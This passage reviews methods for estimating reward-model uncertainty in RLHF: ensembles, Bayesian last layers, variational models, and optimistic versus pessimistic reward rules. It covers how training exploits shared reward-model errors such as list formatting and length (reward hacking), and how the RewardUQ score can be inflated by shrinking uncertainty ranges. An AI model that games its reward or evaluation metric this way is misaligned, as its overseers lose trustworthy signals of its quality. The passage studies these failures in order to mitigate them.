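For ensembles, the uncertainty is usually the standard deviation of the members' scores. The scores first need a common baseline, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. Two members could agree on every comparison while one scores all the answers 5 points higher, and their standard deviation would suggest high uncertainty. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

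A Bayesian last layer represents each answer by a list of features $z$ from a frozen language model and calculates the score as $\theta^\top z$. The uncertainty of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior and $w$ is a weight that is largest for close comparisons. Each comparison adds information only about the ways in which its two answers differ. If no pair ever differed in its use of lists, the model stays as uncertain about lists as its prior. But if the frozen network gives a real citation and an invented one the same features, this method can't express any doubt about the difference.

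*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a variational model that builds each score from factors that can't be negative and are mostly close to zero. The model fits distributions over the factors in each answer to represent noise, and over the importance of each factor to represent ignorance. The training objective multiplies the divergence from the prior by a setting $\eta$. This is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/\eta$, so the width of the belief depends on how the designer tunes $\eta$.

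Ensembles that use less compute than full ones tend to have less varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were less prone to exploitation than ensembles of linear heads. Averaging the members' weights into a single network also saves compute, but it leaves no disagreement to measure.

### How RewardUQ compares the methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is a framework for testing these estimates on equal terms. It turns each score and its uncertainty into a range, and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ of these are confident, the ranking score is

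$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

The score rises with confident right answers and falls with confident wrong ones, but a model can also raise it by discarding informative uncertainty estimates. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes 5 confident mistakes scores 40/84 − 5/36, or 0.34. If the same model shrinks all its uncertainty ranges to zero, every prediction becomes confident and the score rises to 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40.

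Two separate calibration measures partly guard against this. One compares predicted probabilities with how often people chose each answer, and the other penalises ranges that are too narrow to cover those frequencies. Yang and colleagues required reasonable values on both before they used the ranking score to choose each method's settings. Very wide ranges would pass the second check but make every prediction unconfident and give a ranking score of 0.

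The overlap rule also ignores covariance. The ranges for two answers can overlap even when there is no doubt about which is better, as with the coffee robot's two carries, whose difference in reward was known exactly.

The study compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers tuned them on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets. They tested all the methods on the RewardBench benchmark. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The paper doesn't report an overall margin for either result or recommend a single method.

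The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference comparisons. LoRA and dropout, which adjust the model itself, did better when starting from a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. These results cover only fixed sets of answers, since the researchers chose not to test what happens when a language model trains against the scores.

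### How training finds overrated answers

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, happens when training or selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. It can happen even when the reward model is right on average. Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 32 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average 2.93 above the mean, and half of that excess is error. The selected answer's true quality is therefore on average 1.46 above the mean, compared with 2.07 for the best of the 32.

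Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit for errors with sufficiently thin tails. The expected overstatement in the best-scoring of $K$ answers, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

where $v$ limits the spread of the errors. In the example above, quality still improves with more answers, just more slowly than the score. Training can do worse than that, because it moves the language model towards kinds of answer that nobody compared, where the errors may be much larger. Leo Gao and colleagues documented the usual pattern in 2023: as training continues, the score from the reward model and the score from a stronger "gold" model drift apart.

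### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\tau$ is the weight on the penalty (many papers write $\beta$, which has a different meaning here), the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive two answers to the question of what number should replace $r$ in this formula when the reward model outputs a distribution.

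The optimistic one treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as the probability that an answer counts as optimal, and averages this probability over the possible rewards. The effective reward is then $\tau \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}]$. For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, completing the square in the exponent gives

$$\frac{r}{\tau} - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu}{\tau} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{\big(r - \mu - \sigma^2/\tau\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

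The last term is another bell curve of the same width, so it integrates to the same constant as the original and cancels. Multiplying the rest by $\tau$ gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Uncertainty raises the effective reward because a reward above the mean increases the exponential more than a reward equally far below it decreases the exponential.

The pessimistic rule imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays $\tau$ times the divergence between them:

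$$\min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, D(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

For a Gaussian, the adversary's best choice is to shift the bell curve down by some amount $\delta$, which adds a penalty of $\tau\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ (with natural logarithms). The total, $\mu - \delta + \tau\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, is smallest when $\delta = \sigma^2/\tau$, where it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$.

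Suppose one answer is certainly worth 1, and another is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Both have a mean of 1. The second answer's effective reward depends on the rule:

| Rule | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Gaussian formula, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$ | −1 | −3 |
| Worst case | −1 | −1 |

If the original model gave the two answers equal probability, then with $\tau = 1$, optimism makes the uncertain answer nearly four times as likely as the certain one, while pessimism makes it about a quarter as likely. The Gaussian formula overcorrects when the distribution isn't Gaussian. At $\tau = 0.5$, it assigns −3 to an answer worth at least −1.

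Three rules that developers already used for ensembles are special cases of the pessimistic formula. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, a very small one gives the worst member's score, and a Gaussian belief gives a penalty on the variance, similar to the cautious planning rule that subtracts standard deviations. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the size of this penalty to $1/2\tau$ instead of tuning it. That choice is a convention, since they use the same $\tau$ for the adversary and the language model only for simplicity. It also relies on a good estimate of the variance, and they calculate that with five ensemble members the estimate is typically off by about 71%.

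Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either formula, because optimizing the mean still gives the highest expected reward after subtracting the usual penalty. The argument for pessimism is that training will push the language model toward the reward model's mistakes. The paper illustrates its formulas with an invented ensemble of ten scores but has no experiments, so the evidence for pessimism comes from elsewhere.

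### Ensembles that agree while wrong

In an early study of ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation, but averaging the models' scores did not when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

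Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels instead of the synthetic ones in the earlier experiments, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On the summary task, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. Using the mean minus the standard deviation made little difference compared with using the mean alone.

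Even the more varied ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, in which case they became short and left out numbers. Every member gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls between familiar answers, but that their members extrapolate in the same direction when answers are unlike anything in the training data.

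Correlated errors limit what averaging can achieve, just as they did for correlated ratings. Afrin and Shihab show that they also reduce disagreement between the models. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. For five models with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

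| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A penalty on disagreement between reward models is largest when their errors differ and averaging has already removed most of the error, and smallest when the models share an error that averaging can't remove. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the scores.

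### Newer tests of uncertainty penalties

Afrin and Shihab tested several ways of combining five reward models on school maths problems with computer-checkable answers. The ensemble overestimated the quality of the selected answers less than single models did, and it picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule, including taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, measurably improved on the plain mean. The test had little power to detect a difference, because the answers came from a small language model that solved only 3% of the problems, and 59% of the prompts had no correct answer to select.

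Duan and colleagues report larger gains from their variational model. After training on 40,000 comparisons with Gemma 2B, a small network, it predicted 74.2% of new choices correctly, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On examples built so that the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Neither test measures whether the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, so the gains may come from its sparse factors rather than from modeling uncertainty.

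They also had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers from a language model before and after training with this reward model. On average, the experts preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31%. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is wide. The comparison also didn't include a language model trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show that the new reward model caused the difference.

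*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in reinforcement learning by using a model that estimates quantiles of the reward. It compares uncertainty estimates by measuring prediction error on the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty under each method. This tests whether a method can identify its reliable predictions, but not whether its estimates are the right size, because halving them all would select the same answers.

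### What could serve as the ideal learner

Researchers also have no ideal learner to compare a reward model against when the data come from real people, but they can use three substitutes, each of which isolates a different kind of error.

The most common stand-in for the true reward is a larger "gold" reward model. In synthetic experiments, the gold model generates the training labels, so its scores are correct by definition. Researchers can therefore measure overoptimisation and regret exactly, but only for a simulated judge, which may be easier to imitate than real people.

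With human labels, the gold model is itself a learner and may share the errors of the models it evaluates, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. Their larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and it revealed less overoptimisation than a separate language model used as a judge. Independent noise in the gold model has the opposite effect, making the errors of an ensemble's members seem correlated, as Afrin and Shihab prove. If five models had unrelated errors of variance 1, and the gold model's own error also had a variance of 1, the five models' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

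Two gold models with independent errors would solve that problem, but such models are hard to find. In one of Afrin and Shihab's checks, the rankings from two judges of different origins had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of judge could therefore change the conclusions of a study of open-ended answers.

Repeated human labels can show how much people disagree. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 prefer the first, a model that predicted 95% was overconfident about that pair. With the usual single label per pair, a tester can check calibration only on average across many pairs. Repetition is expensive because a precise estimate needs many labels. Ten labels leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a hundred still leave nearly 5. Repetition also reproduces any bias that people share, such as choosing longer answers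 without reading them properly.

Comparing an approximate posterior with an exact one on a small problem can reveal the approximation error, as ValueWalk's near-exact posterior did in the grid worlds. Suppose a reward model has one feature, whether an answer cites a source, and a prior on that feature's weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In all five comparisons, people choose the answer that cites a source.

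| Calculation | Centre of the belief | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.45 | 1.24 |
| Bayesian last layer with the full formula | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| The same without the weights $w$ | 2.13 | 0.44 |

The full formula comes close to the exact answer. *RewardUQ* uses the version without weights, which takes less computation to update as new comparisons arrive, but in this example its belief is about a third as wide as it should be. The study's calibration checks partly account for this error because they test the final ranges against people's choices, whatever formula produced them. Comparing the formula with an exact posterior tests it more directly, but the exact posterior, like any ideal learner, can rest on the same wrong assumptions about people as the approximation.
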